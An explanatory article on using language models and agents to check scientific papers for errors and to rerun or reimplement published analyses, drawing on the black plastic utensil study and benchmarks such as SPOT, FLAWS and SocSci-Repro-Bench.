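# Automating scientific research with AI: from finding errors in papers to replicating studies and producing new ones

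## What is the difference between checking, reproducing, replicating and originating a study?

Automating scientific research means using computer systems to look for mistakes in papers, repeat a published analysis, test a finding on new data, or carry out a whole study from the first question to the finished manuscript. Most current systems rely on language models, programs that learn from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. This lets them read a paper, answer questions about it and write code. The tasks differ in what a system needs before it can start and in how people can judge its work. A much-discussed paper about black plastic household goods illustrates these differences.

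### One paper, four tasks

In *From e-waste to living space*, Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2024) looked for flame retardants in black plastic products sold in the United States. Manufacturers add these chemicals to television and computer casings, and recycling carries some of that plastic into products that don't need flame retardants, such as spatulas, toys and hair accessories. The team screened 203 products for bromine, sent the 20 most suspicious for full chemical analysis, and found flame retardants in 85% of them. They also estimated that a person cooking with a contaminated utensil would take in 34,700 nanograms (ng) a day of one compound, BDE-209.

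The authors compared this estimate with the US Environmental Protection Agency's reference dose, a daily intake that serves as a reference point for possible harm. The dose is 7,000 ng per kilogram of body weight, or 420,000 ng for a 60 kg adult, but the paper gave 42,000. The estimate was 83% of that incorrect figure, and the authors wrote that intake "would approach" the reference dose, when it was 8% of the correct one. Joe Schwarcz, who directs McGill University's Office for Science and Society, spotted the missing zero, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Your black plastic kitchen utensils aren't so toxic after all* (2024). The authors then fixed the number in a first correction, Liu, Brandsma and Schreder's *Corrigendum to 'From e-waste to living space'* (2024).

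Finding this error required only the text of the paper and one multiplication. In *How a simple math error sparked a panic* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman said he could see how reviewers missed it "with all those zeros floating around". He was more critical of the authors, and suggested that they didn't recheck the wrong number because it suited their story. The Black Spatula Project, an open initiative that tests how many errors language models can find in papers, is named after this case.

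A second mistake was harder to find. Liu, Brandsma and Schreder had estimated how much of the chemicals in a utensil ends up in a meal, using a formula from a 2018 study by Kuang and colleagues, who had measured how much BDE-209 passes into hot cooking oil. In a second correction, *Corrigendum to 'From e-waste to living space'* (2025), they said that they had misinterpreted the formula. The new calculation multiplies the median concentration in four contaminated utensils (250,000 ng per gram) by the share that passes into the oil (0.117) and by the formula's remaining factor (0.27). This gives about 7,900 ng a day, roughly 1/53 of the reference dose. Finding the mistake required the table of measurements, the 2018 formula and a new calculation, because the paper's abstract and discussion would not have revealed it.

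It also required decisions. In *A Failed Quest*, his account of trying to get the paper retracted, the industrial chemist Mark Jones worked through the supplementary tables. He concluded that the original 34,700 was the mean for all 20 analysed products, including toys and hair accessories, although the abstract called it the median for kitchen utensils. The arithmetic supports this, since the formula converts the mean concentration of 1,095 mg per kilogram to about 34,600 ng a day. Jones says the authors still maintain that they reported the median for utensils.

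Jones disputes the corrected figure too. It leaves out three utensils whose BDE-209 was too low to quantify, and counting them as zero lowers the average to 3,480. When he also assumes that only the slotted turners ever sit in hot oil, the average over nine utensils is 176. He prefers an answer of zero, because the laboratory had sampled the handles. The same measurements and formula can therefore give anything from zero to 7,900 ng a day, depending on what the analyst decides to include.

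All of this concerns the same 20 objects. To learn whether the black plastic now in shops carries flame retardants, someone would have to buy another batch and measure it. Someone could also cook with the utensils and test the food to find out how far the 2018 experiments overstate or understate leaching in an ordinary kitchen, which Liu and colleagues concede in their second correction is unknown.

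Someone has to choose a study's question before anyone can check, reproduce or replicate the work. Whether a mistake invalidates a study depends on that question, which recalculation can't supply. In both corrections, the authors say their conclusions stand because the study was meant to determine whether household products contained flame retardants and whether the type of plastic predicted contamination, not whether the exposure was dangerous. Jones, who read it as a paper about risk, thinks the errors warrant retraction. The authors are right that a faulty reference dose doesn't affect the chemical measurements. But the comparison with that dose was what made the finding sound urgent, and they chose to include it.

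### A vocabulary for the tasks

Researchers have used "reproduce" and "replicate" loosely for decades. In *A Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility and Replicability in Economics*, the economists Dreber and Johannesson (2023) proposed a scheme that many later projects have adopted or adapted. In this scheme, reproduction means trying to obtain a study's results again from the same data, while replication means testing the study's claim on new data. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), who build AI agents for this work, summarise the scheme and split reproduction into three types in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*.

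*Rerunning* a study means executing the original authors' code on their data. This often fails because the data or code is unavailable. Dreber and Johannesson describe a 1986 attempt on 54 macroeconomics papers in which the team could get data and code for only nine and recovered the results of two.

*Reimplementation* means writing new code from the paper's description of its method and running it on the same data. This tests the description as well as the result, because even a careful reader will get a different number if the paper leaves out a step. Jones's work on the supplementary tables was a reimplementation.

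*Robustness checking* reanalyses the same data in other reasonable ways to see whether the result holds. It matters because researchers can try several defensible analyses and report only the one that gives the result they want, which is called specification search or p-hacking. People who check studies can also report selectively, so the Institute for Replication, which organises reproductions in the social sciences, warns its volunteers against reporting only the checks in which an effect disappears.

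Replication can be direct or conceptual. A direct replication repeats the original design and analysis on new data, for example by running the same tests on new spatulas. A conceptual replication tests the same hypothesis with a different method, for example by cooking with the spatulas and testing the food.

In Dreber and Johannesson's scheme, an original study is the study that someone later reproduces or replicates. When people claim that a machine does research, the term needs a stricter definition: a study whose question, design, analysis and write-up are not copied from an earlier one. Error checking means looking for mistakes in a finished paper, from its text alone or with its data and code. It is not one of the scheme's five types, because a checker need not obtain any result again.

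| Task | What the machine receives | What it must supply | What tells us whether it succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error checking | The finished paper, sometimes with data and code | A list of suspected mistakes, with reasons | An expert or the authors confirm each mistake; papers with known errors show what the machine missed |
| Rerunning | The paper, the data and the authors' code | A working software environment and small repairs, such as file paths | The output matches the published numbers |
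| Reimplementation | The data and a description of the method | New code, and a decision wherever the description is silent | The output falls close to the published numbers |
| Replication | The claim and the original method | New data and an analysis of them | No published number settles it; people compare the direction, significance and size of the effect with the original |
| Original study | A broad topic, or less | The question, design, data, analysis and write-up | Expert judgement at first, later reproduction and replication by others |

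The AI's work gets harder to grade further down the table. A program can score a rerun by comparing two columns of figures. When a replication disagrees with the original, the replicator may have made a mistake, the original claim may be false, or the effect may exist in one population but not the other. An original study is harder to grade because there is no earlier result to compare it with.

In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) use "reproducibility" for both close reimplementation and robustness, and point out that the two need different standards. A close reimplementation should match the published number, while the result of a robustness check should fall within the range of answers that competent analysts give.

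In machine learning, a replication creates new data by running the experiment again. A typical paper trains a model and reports its score on a test, so repeating the training produces fresh measurements, even with the same images or sentences as input. This takes computing time, whereas a chemist would have to buy materials. Kohler and colleagues count new data differently. In their table of ten earlier systems, they credit only one with using new data, a social-science benchmark in which the agent searches for a new dataset, and none of those for machine learning. The same kind of work can therefore be called a replication in one paper and a reproduction in another.

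Success at one task is weak evidence of success at the next, as studies by human researchers show. Brodeur and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, reproduced about 85% of the published claims they examined using the original data and code. When they varied the analysis, 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, collected new evidence on 274 claims and found a significant effect in the original direction for 151 (55%). The samples differ, so these percentages are only roughly comparable. Brodeur and colleagues drew on leading journals that require authors to share data and code, and they describe their reproduction rate as a possible upper bound.

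### Agents, scaffolds and scores

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. To rerun an analysis, it has to open files, execute code, read error messages and try again. An *agent* is a language model that works in this kind of loop using tools, which may include web search. The *scaffold* is the software around the model that gives it the tools, a memory and a sequence of steps. Kohler and colleagues put one model, GPT-5.4, into three scaffolds and got different results from each, so a score measures the model and scaffold together.

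Scores for error checkers come mostly as precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of flagged errors that are real errors, and *recall* is the share of real errors that the checker flags. Suppose that 20 papers in a pile of 100 contain one error each, and that a checker flags 25 papers, 15 of them correctly. Its precision is 15 out of 25, or 60%. Its recall is 15 out of 20, or 75%. It has also flagged 10 of the 80 sound papers, which gives a *false-positive rate* of 12.5%. (For a filter that decides which studies to let through, a false positive is an unsound study that it accepts, and the rate is the share of unsound studies that get past it.)

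Precision depends on how common errors are. If the same checker is run on 1,000 papers of which only 20 contain an error, it still finds 15 of them, but it also flags 12.5% of the 980 sound papers, about 122. Its precision falls from 60% to 11%. Precision measured on a test set with many faulty papers can therefore overstate how precise a tool will be when most of the papers it checks are sound.

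### What it costs to do this by hand

People want to automate these tasks because reanalysis by humans takes so many people. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) describes a project that aimed to have at least five people independently reanalyse one claim from each of 100 studies. It took 457 analysts to produce 504 reanalyses. The organisers chose five per study because they thought they could recruit at most 500 analysts. Of 1,141 researchers who signed up, 459 took on a dataset and submitted their work by the original or an extended deadline. Dropouts and delays forced several rounds of recruitment, and some analysts struggled to open or interpret the datasets, which meant writing to the original authors. Money was a smaller problem, since analysts who met the budget deadline received a flat $100 per reanalysis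 and the fees cannot have come to much more than $50,000.

The Institute for Replication's effort was similar in size, with Brodeur and 375 coauthors working on 110 articles. Teams spent an average of 13 active days on each paper, though this varied widely, and wrote reports of about 19 pages. More experienced teams found lower robustness, and Brodeur and colleagues think the overall rate would probably have been lower if equally qualified teams had taken every paper.

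Both projects are much smaller than SCORE, a programme on the credibility of social and behavioural research from which Aczel and colleagues drew their 100 studies. SCORE began in 2019, according to The New York Times (2026), and published its main results in April 2026. It involved 865 researchers (Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026), but its replications covered only 164 papers.

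According to Holtdirk and colleagues, a reanalyst inspects the materials, finds the right files and variables, prepares the data, turns the paper's prose into code, runs it, and compares the result with the published one. Nearly all of that is reading and programming, which language models can attempt. Replication can also require work that code alone cannot do. For some of their experiments, the SCORE teams had to recruit volunteers and run the study again.

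## How do automated checkers find errors, and how often are they right?

Programs searched papers for errors before language models could read them, and each of these older tools applies one rule. *Statcheck* recomputes p-values in psychology papers. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Psychologists usually report it with a test statistic and the degrees of freedom, a number that depends on the sample size, and those two numbers determine the p-value. A t statistic of 2.20 with 28 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.036, so statcheck flags a paper that reports 0.01. It can raise a false alarm when the authors ran a one-sided test, which halves the p-value. Penn Libraries, in *the role of ai*, suggests that statcheck could inspire similar tools in other fields.

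*GRIM*, short for granularity-related inconsistency of means, tests whether an average is arithmetically possible. Suppose 25 people answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7. Their answers add up to a whole number, and the mean is that total divided by 25, so the possible means are 0.04 apart. A total of 86 gives 3.44 and 87 gives 3.48, so no total gives 3.47. If a paper reports 3.47, something in it must be wrong, but GRIM can't show what. The authors may have mistyped the mean or made up the data, or six people may have skipped the question, since 19 answers that add up to 66 have a mean that rounds to 3.47. With 100 people or more, the possible means are at most 0.01 apart, so any mean with two decimals passes.

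*Seek and Blastn* checks gene sequences in papers. Biologists often use short pieces of DNA or RNA that should bind to one particular gene, and they print the sequences in their papers. The tool extracts each sequence, looks it up in a database of known genes, and checks whether it matches the gene named in the paper. If it matches a different gene, the experiment can't have worked as described.

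Anyone can repeat these checks by hand, so it is easy to tell whether a flag is correct. But none of the three tools would have caught the missing zero in the black plastic study, because a program can't multiply 7,000 by 60 until it has identified, from ordinary prose, that 7,000 is a dose per kilogram and 60 is a body weight.

### Language models as general checkers

Volunteers in the Black Spatula Project used language models to look for problems in papers, including calculation errors, unsupported conclusions, figures that don't match the text, and invalid citations. They tried different models and prompts on papers that authors had withdrawn, and the organisers recruited experts to verify the output. The project had analysed around 500 papers by the time heise online published *No more calculation errors?*, which also describes a second project, YesNoError. According to Academica's *How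 AI tools are being used to identify errors in research papers*, a summary of a 2025 Nature article, some researchers feared that false positives from both projects would damage the reputations of people who had done nothing wrong.

By August 2026 the tools had improved enough that Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (2026) described them as adept at finding faults in decades-old papers and reference databases. An error in a database can do more harm than one in a paper, because researchers use database values without checking the original measurements.

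### How the checkers work

The simplest checkers send the whole paper to a model in a single call and ask it to review the paper or find errors. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, explain that this falls short on difficult mathematics because a model has to write out a great deal of reasoning to verify a dense proof, and one call has limited room for it. Calling the model many times and pooling the answers finds more errors but also produces more false flags. In their illustration, each call lists ten issues and has a 10% chance of finding a critical error. Ten calls then leave a person with about 100 issues to read for one expected hit. If the calls are independent, there is still a 35% chance that all ten miss the error.

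A second model call can remove some of the false flags. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built a checker in which GPT-5 first lists objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations. A second GPT-5 call discards those it judges unfounded and marks those that could change a result or mislead a reader. Other modules sort the mistakes by type and propose corrections. Because the same model does both the detecting and the filtering, it probably makes some of the same errors in both steps, so the filter can miss false flags that result from them.

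Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) splits the review among several AI agents. The first divides the paper into segments, each a set of pages on one theme, such as the theory or the experiments, and allots more computation to dense and complex segments. Review agents then check one segment each, with the full paper as context. A final agent merges their reports, removes duplicates, and uses Google search to catch reported errors that rely on papers or theorems that don't exist.

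Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAIReview, an open-source checker, against its competitors in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*. OpenAIReview goes through a paper one passage at a time, keeping a running summary of the definitions, equations and claims so far. The model can then detect a symbol that contradicts a definition from several sections earlier without processing the entire paper at once.

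In all these designs, a language model decides whether something is wrong. Skepthical, which Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, both built and tested, hands part of that decision to ordinary software. It has four modules:

- The mathematics module extracts the key statements and uses computer algebra, software that manipulates symbols by exact rules, to test whether two expressions are equal and whether the units agree.
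- The numerics module writes and runs Python code to check that the paper's numbers are consistent.
- The citations module retrieves each cited paper and gives it to a model along with the claim that it should support.
- The general module combines reports from models by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

The first two modules resemble statcheck and GRIM, except that a language model chooses what to compute. Other developers have begun to offer citation checking separately. *Google Antigravity* (Mazumdar, Willmore and colleagues, 2026) presents a Citation Checker for scientists.

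### Tests on errors that authors admitted

To measure recall, testers need to know which errors a paper contains. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, searched papers that authors had withdrawn from the preprint server arXiv, and comments on PubPeer, a website where readers criticise published work. They kept an error only if a reader could see it in the paper itself and the paper's authors had acknowledged it. Their benchmark, SPOT, has 83 papers with 91 errors, of which 37 are in equations or proofs and 27 are duplicated images. Thirty-two of the 91 errors led to a retraction.

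OpenAI's o3, the best of the ten models Son and colleagues tried, found 21.1% of the acknowledged errors (recall), but only 6.1% of its flags matched one (precision). They counted the rest as false, though some could have been real mistakes that nobody had acknowledged. When experts checked the flags on a few papers, they found only one such mistake, a surface area in square centimetres that should have been in square metres. Other flags came from misreading. For example, o3 flagged a chemistry paper for recommending an acid concentration of 0.006 to 0.016 M (moles per litre) and then using 0.2 M, but the lower figures described the final mixture and the higher one described the acid before it was added.

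Results also varied from run to run. Over four runs, o3 found 37.8% of the errors at least once. In a single run, it found 33.6% of the equation and proof errors but none of the duplicated images.

A year later, Jayaram and colleagues used the 26 mathematics and computer science papers in SPOT that had equation or proof errors, 29 errors in all. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the errors (55.2%), and PAT, running on the same model, found 26 (89.7%). In one paper on Banach spaces, the single call accepted a false claim, while PAT constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

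Jayaram and colleagues list the original 21.1% beside these results, which makes the progress look larger than it was. The 21.1% covers every type of error, including the image errors that o3 always missed, so the 33.6% for equations and proofs is a closer baseline. The grading also differed. A flag in the original test had to match both the recorded location and the error, while the later grader accepted any logically equivalent description. A co-author audited the later grader's verdicts. The comparison between PAT and the single call avoids both problems, because the same grader judged both on the same papers.

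The test measures only recall, however. Jayaram and colleagues don't report how many false flags came with the 26 hits. They argue that if arXiv had run even a single model call on every submission, authors would have caught more than half of these errors before posting. That may be true of these papers, but arXiv would also be flagging sound papers, and the test included none.

SPOT also covers only errors that someone had already noticed, although the main reason to build a checker is to find mistakes that every reader has missed. The withdrawals were public, so a newer model might have learned of them in training, but this may matter less than it seems. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed retracted articles. The models recognised only 12% to 18% of them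 as retracted, but they were smaller than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which might recognise more.

### Tests on planted errors

Retraction notices are often vague, and turning them into a test takes a lot of manual work, so many testers put errors into papers themselves. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite passages of accepted machine-learning papers so that a central claim no longer held, producing 713 paper-error pairs. Each checker could name ten passages, most suspicious first. GPT-5 did best, with the error among its ten passages 39.1% of the time and among its first three 19.2%.

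Zubeldia and colleagues varied the kind and severity of error. They took 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints from 2026, all newer than the training data of the models they tested, and made three faulty copies of each. Each copy had one error in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one general error, such as a conflict between the methods and results. A subtle numerical error might be a difference in the second decimal between the abstract and the body, and a blatant one might be percentages that add up to more than 100. One astrophysics paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors, so there were 357 errors rather than 360.

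Each model received either a one-sentence request for a journal referee's report or a 978-line prompt compiled from Skepthical's instructions. The tests also included Claude Code, an agent that can run code and fetch papers, with Claude Opus 4.7 as its model. The table gives the percentage of planted errors found, first in astrophysics and then in machine learning.

| Checker | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
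|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 4 / 0 | 13 / 4 | 2 / 11 | 27 / 29 | 12 / 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 11 / 27 | 58 / 58 | 45 / 62 | 36 / 58 | 37 / 51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 9 / 13 | 56 / 56 | 33 / 40 | 49 / 67 | 37 / 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 21 / 58 | 79 / 84 | 55 / 78 | 58 / 69 | 53 / 72 |
| Claude Code, one sentence | 9 / 16 | 42 / 42 | 19 / 24 | 44 / 56 | 29 / 34 |
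| Claude Code, long prompt | 27 / 60 | 91 / 87 | 71 / 71 | 56 / 76 | 61 / 73 |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 22 / 29 | 80 / 80 | 74 / 78 | 67 / 69 | 61 / 64 |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 18 / 58 | 80 / 91 | 76 / 91 | 73 / 84 | 61 / 81 |
| Skepthical | 47 / 53 | 80 / 91 | 74 / 78 | 82 / 84 | 71 / 77 |

For some models, the prompt greatly affects how many errors they find. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 2% of the mathematical errors in astrophysics when asked for a referee's report and 45% with the long prompt. In Jayaram and colleagues' test, a single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55% of the errors. Recall therefore depends on the model, the prompt and the set of errors, and a user who just asks a chatbot to review a paper may get much lower recall than the published figure.

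Claude Code had access to tools but did not always use them. With the one-sentence prompt, it read the paper and replied without running any code, and it found fewer errors than a single call to the same model. With the long prompt, it wrote 21 Python scripts over the astrophysics papers and found 91% of their numerical errors, the best result in that column. It never fetched a cited paper, though it could have. Skepthical's scaffold requires fetching cited papers, which explains its lead on astrophysics citations. That lead disappears in machine learning, probably because the models already know much of the literature.

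Skepthical, which makes many calls to models from three companies, had the highest total in astrophysics, but one call with a good prompt did about as well. When Zubeldia and colleagues shortened the long prompt and gave it to GPT-5.5, the model found 69% of the astrophysics errors and 76% of those in machine learning. This narrowed the gap shown in the table to one or two points, which is within the statistical error.

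Nguyen and colleagues in Chicago tested more fields, from econometrics to genomics, and more kinds of reasoning error. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 found 71.6% of their planted errors, while a single prompt to the same model found 59.8%. It found 85% of the flaws in experimental design or analysis and 83% of the false claims, but only 47% of the small edits to formulas, such as a flipped sign or a changed subscript. Some of the apparent misses may be edits that did not create real errors. When the team examined 40 of the planted errors by hand, they judged 33 to be genuine, two not to be errors and five ambiguous. The doubtful ones were mostly altered numbers and empirical claims. Combining the errors found by six models raised the share detected to 83.3%, so some errors missed by one model were caught by another.

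Older open models do much worse. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in conference submissions and gave the papers to Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, two models that accept images as well as text. The models found 12.1% of the errors, or 22.2% with a one-sentence instruction to cross-check the paper. They found fewer when they were also given the papers' figures, and half of the reviews written from text alone described figures the models had never received.

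At the other extreme, *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) reports near-perfect recall on economics papers that estimate the effects of public policies. The first reasoning models found about 30% of the errors in its benchmark. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The 99% is for papers with a single planted error, and the precision estimate comes from an earlier model. Still, models have improved so quickly that the scores of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 probably understate what the newest models can do.

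High recall on planted errors may not carry over to natural ones. Language models wrote most of the planted errors, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that these may be easy for other language models to spot. Planted errors also tend to make a paper inconsistent. If a tester changes a number in the abstract, the original number is still in the results, and a checker only has to notice the mismatch. Authors often carry a mistake through consistently, as Liu and colleagues did with the leaching formula in the black plastic study.

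### How many flags are false?

A checker can reach high recall by flagging nearly everything, and some do. In a follow-up to his retraction test, Thelwall asked the same three open models whether articles in eight journals had clear errors in their research methods, and told them to leave out anything they were unsure about. They answered yes for between 58% and nearly 100% of the articles, and the rate varied more by model than by journal. Thelwall checked 30 articles by hand and found plausible problems in two, but both were too complex for him to be sure. Other claims were wrong or concerned trivial slips, such as a missing decimal point.

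Bianchi and colleagues' checker also reported at least one mistake in 99.2% of 2,500 published machine-learning papers, with an average of 4.66 per paper. But when the researchers checked 316 reported mistakes from 60 papers, they confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. They considered 86 of the confirmed mistakes substantive, and most of the rest were minor. In one substantive case, a paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when it had about 0.3 million.

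The contrast with SPOT's 6.1% comes partly from better models and partly from what counts as an error. Bianchi and colleagues count a flagged wrong cross-reference as correct, while SPOT counts it as a false alarm unless it is among the paper's acknowledged errors. The 60 papers were also a favourable sample, because the checker had already marked each as having a potentially substantive mistake. Even if the 83.2% held for all 2,500 papers, roughly 2,000 of the 11,650 or so flags would be false. To estimate recall, the team planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of the errors.

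Zubeldia and colleagues estimated false alarms by running every checker on the unaltered preprints. Their false-positive rate is the share of flags that their judges considered clearly false, not the share of sound papers that a checker flags. Skepthical's rate was 2.8% in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning, and most other systems were below 10%. In machine learning, the long prompt raised the single models' rates to between 11.5% and 22.7%.

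Mathematical flags were the least reliable. Across the leading systems combined, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general flags. But no human assessed any of these flags. Language models assessed the general and citation flags, and may make the same mistakes as the checkers. Skepthical's own mathematics module assessed the mathematical flags, which favours Skepthical. Experts in the field therefore need to confirm the low overall rates of false flags.

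An episode from November 2026 shows why experts matter. A widely shared post on X announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. Durrett (2026), in *In defense of astrophysics*, examined the claim with Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist. The project screened about 50,000 papers, but only for things like plagiarism and leftover chatbot text, and found little. All 872 errors came from 659 papers that it checked more closely.

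The first error on the list was a paper's claim that its galaxy simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the wording was perhaps generous, but he found it supported by evidence and did not consider it an error. The suggested correction depended on a single calibration that astronomers generally avoid relying on. Durrett concludes that many of the 872 listed errors are the AI's mistakes. Torrey looked at only a few, so the true share is unknown, but the project published the accusations before anyone with his expertise had checked them.

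The mathematician Alonso Castillo-Ramirez had a better experience when he checked the flags before publishing anything. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (2026), he describes running a few dozen papers from his own research areas through AI tools. They flagged mistakes in five, and all five were real. In one of these, a paper he had co-written in 2023, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found a mistake in the proof of a theorem, in a section he had long doubted. Five flags are too few to show how often the tools' flags are right, and he can't know what the tools missed in the other papers. But he could settle these claims himself by working through the proof, whereas the astrophysics dispute was about how closely a simulation has to fit the data to count as a match.

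### What authors thought of the feedback

Google offered PAT to authors before they submitted papers to two computer science conferences, STOC in November 2025 and ICML in January 2026. Only the authors saw the feedback. Both trials used a version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, an older model than the one in the SPOT test.

Of the STOC authors who answered the survey, 97% found the feedback helpful, according to *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025). One team learned that their proof was entirely incorrect because of an "embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months." In Jayaram and colleagues' later tally of 124 STOC responses, 11.6% reported a significant gap in their theory that took more than an hour to fix.

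*Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, counts 869 responses from an ICML trial that covered about 4,500 papers. Among authors whose papers contained theory, 35.4% reported a significant gap, and among those whose papers contained experiments, 31% ran new ones. The retrospective reports that 73.3% found the feedback very or mostly helpful, while the PAT paper reports 90.7%, based on 733 responses. The lower figure is the more cautious one to use.

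Far fewer authors thought the feedback was factually sound. It was described as mostly or entirely grounded by 55.8% of STOC respondents and 64.8% of ICML respondents. Jayaram and colleagues consider this a strong positive result, but more than a third of respondents at each conference rated the feedback lower than that. Most respondents were still willing to use the tool again, which is compatible with these ratings because finding one serious bug can make it worth reading several wrong comments. Cohen-Addad and Woodruff say that authors filtered out the hallucinations themselves.

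Surveys like these measure whether authors found the feedback worth their time. They can't measure recall, because authors don't know which errors the tool missed. The people who answer may also be the ones the tool helped most. Votes on individual comments come closer to measuring precision. In a public trial of OpenAIReview, Nguyen and colleagues collected 407 votes for comments and 283 against. A language model sorted the negative votes by likely reason and attributed 38.5% to false positives, 17.3% to trivial complaints, and 22.3% to correct points that the author had dismissed. But users voted on only 2.5% of the 27,587 comments they saw, so the votes don't show how many of the rest were right.

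## Can agents rerun a published analysis, or rebuild it from the paper's description?

An error checker flags possible errors that somebody has to confirm. An agent that has a study's data as well as the paper can recalculate a result and compare it with the published one. If it also has the authors' code, it can start by running that.

### What rerunning involves

Social scientists who share their materials usually post a replication package, a folder of data files, scripts and instructions. A script may not work on another computer because it is written to load data from a folder that existed only on the author's, or because it needs an add-on package whose current version works differently. Even a script that runs perfectly may print hundreds of numbers without showing which of them appear in the paper.

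Xu and Yang (2026), in *Scaling Reproducibility*, describe a workflow that handles these problems in order:

1. It reads the paper's PDF, finds the link to the replication package and downloads the files.
2. It repairs file paths, deals with missing packages, converts file formats and switches off graphics.
3. It runs all the scripts and records every regression coefficient they produce. (A regression coefficient estimates how much an outcome changes when some factor changes by one unit.)
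4. It reads the coefficients in the paper's tables, rounds each computed coefficient to the same number of decimals, and looks for exact matches.

If too few coefficients match, the workflow tries up to three times to fix the problem. Claude, Anthropic's language model, coordinates the workflow by interpreting error messages and choosing repairs. Ordinary statistical software does the calculations, so the model cannot make up a coefficient.

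Xu and Yang demonstrate the workflow on a 2017 study of vote buying in Colombia, whose package has 25 scripts. The workflow matched 31 of the 35 coefficients in the main tables in under four minutes. The other four needed a survey file that the author could not share publicly.

### A trial with the models of 2024

Two years earlier, language models were much worse at this. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta, Marcoci and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial held at seven events between February and November 2024. The trial assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce a few selected results from a published social science study, look for coding errors, and propose and run two robustness checks.

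Thirty-three teams worked without AI, 35 could use ChatGPT however they liked, and 35 followed ChatGPT's instructions. Teams in the last group were not supposed to read the article, the data or the code. They uploaded the files, asked ChatGPT what to do, and ran the code it gave them.

| Outcome | Humans only | Humans with ChatGPT | ChatGPT leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the selected results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
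| Average time to reproduction | 82 min | 93 min | 180 min |
| Major coding errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor coding errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed at least one good robustness check | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Ran at least one good robustness check | 94% | 94% | 57% |

The organisers had already reproduced every selected result with minimal changes to the code, so the 37% reflects ChatGPT's limits rather than flaws in the packages. The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could run Python but not Stata or R, the languages of the original code. In focus groups afterwards, members of the AI-led teams described hallucinations, long debugging loops, and limits on how much text ChatGPT could take in.

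The teams assisted by ChatGPT had no measurable advantage over the teams without it, and they found fewer than half as many major errors. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues mention over-reliance on the AI as a possible reason. The differences in minor errors were not statistically significant. No group did well, and on average the teams missed about 85% of the errors the organisers knew about.

Some of these studies were fully reproducible but still had major coding errors, because a rerun repeats any mistakes in the code. If the black plastic team had posted a script with the reference dose entered as 42,000 ng instead of 420,000 ng, anyone who ran it would have got the same incorrect comparison that was published.

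### Coding agents in 2026

In the 2024 trial, people had to move files and error messages between ChatGPT and their computers. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex don't need this help because they work directly in the folder that contains the files.

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested both on SocSci-Repro-Bench, which has 221 questions about 54 papers. Most questions ask for a number from a table or for what a plot shows. The researchers first ran each paper's code three times by hand and kept only results that matched the published findings every time, so a wrong answer is almost certainly the agent's error. They also removed titles and authors' names from the files and blocked web search so that the agents couldn't look up the answers.

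Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, answered 93.4% of the questions correctly and got every question right for 78.0% of the papers. For Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, the figures were 62.1% and 35.8%. Claude Code's 78.0% is about what randomly scattered mistakes would produce, since the papers average four questions each and an agent with a 93.4% chance of answering each question correctly would get all four right about 76% of the time.

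Codex gave no answer to 17.8% of the questions, often because it couldn't install a missing package or fix a file path. But about a quarter of the answers it did give were wrong, so getting the code to run was only part of its problem. Its prompt was also more detailed than Claude Code's, and with the same prompt as Claude Code it scored 47.2%. These scores are for the early 2026 versions of both products, and later versions may rank differently.

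Ten of the 221 questions have no answer because the necessary data are missing. For example, one paper estimates how many people cheated on a survey in Germany and in the United States, but the authors shared only the German data. An agent asked to reproduce the American figure should reply "No Data". Both agents gave the right reply to all ten questions in every run.

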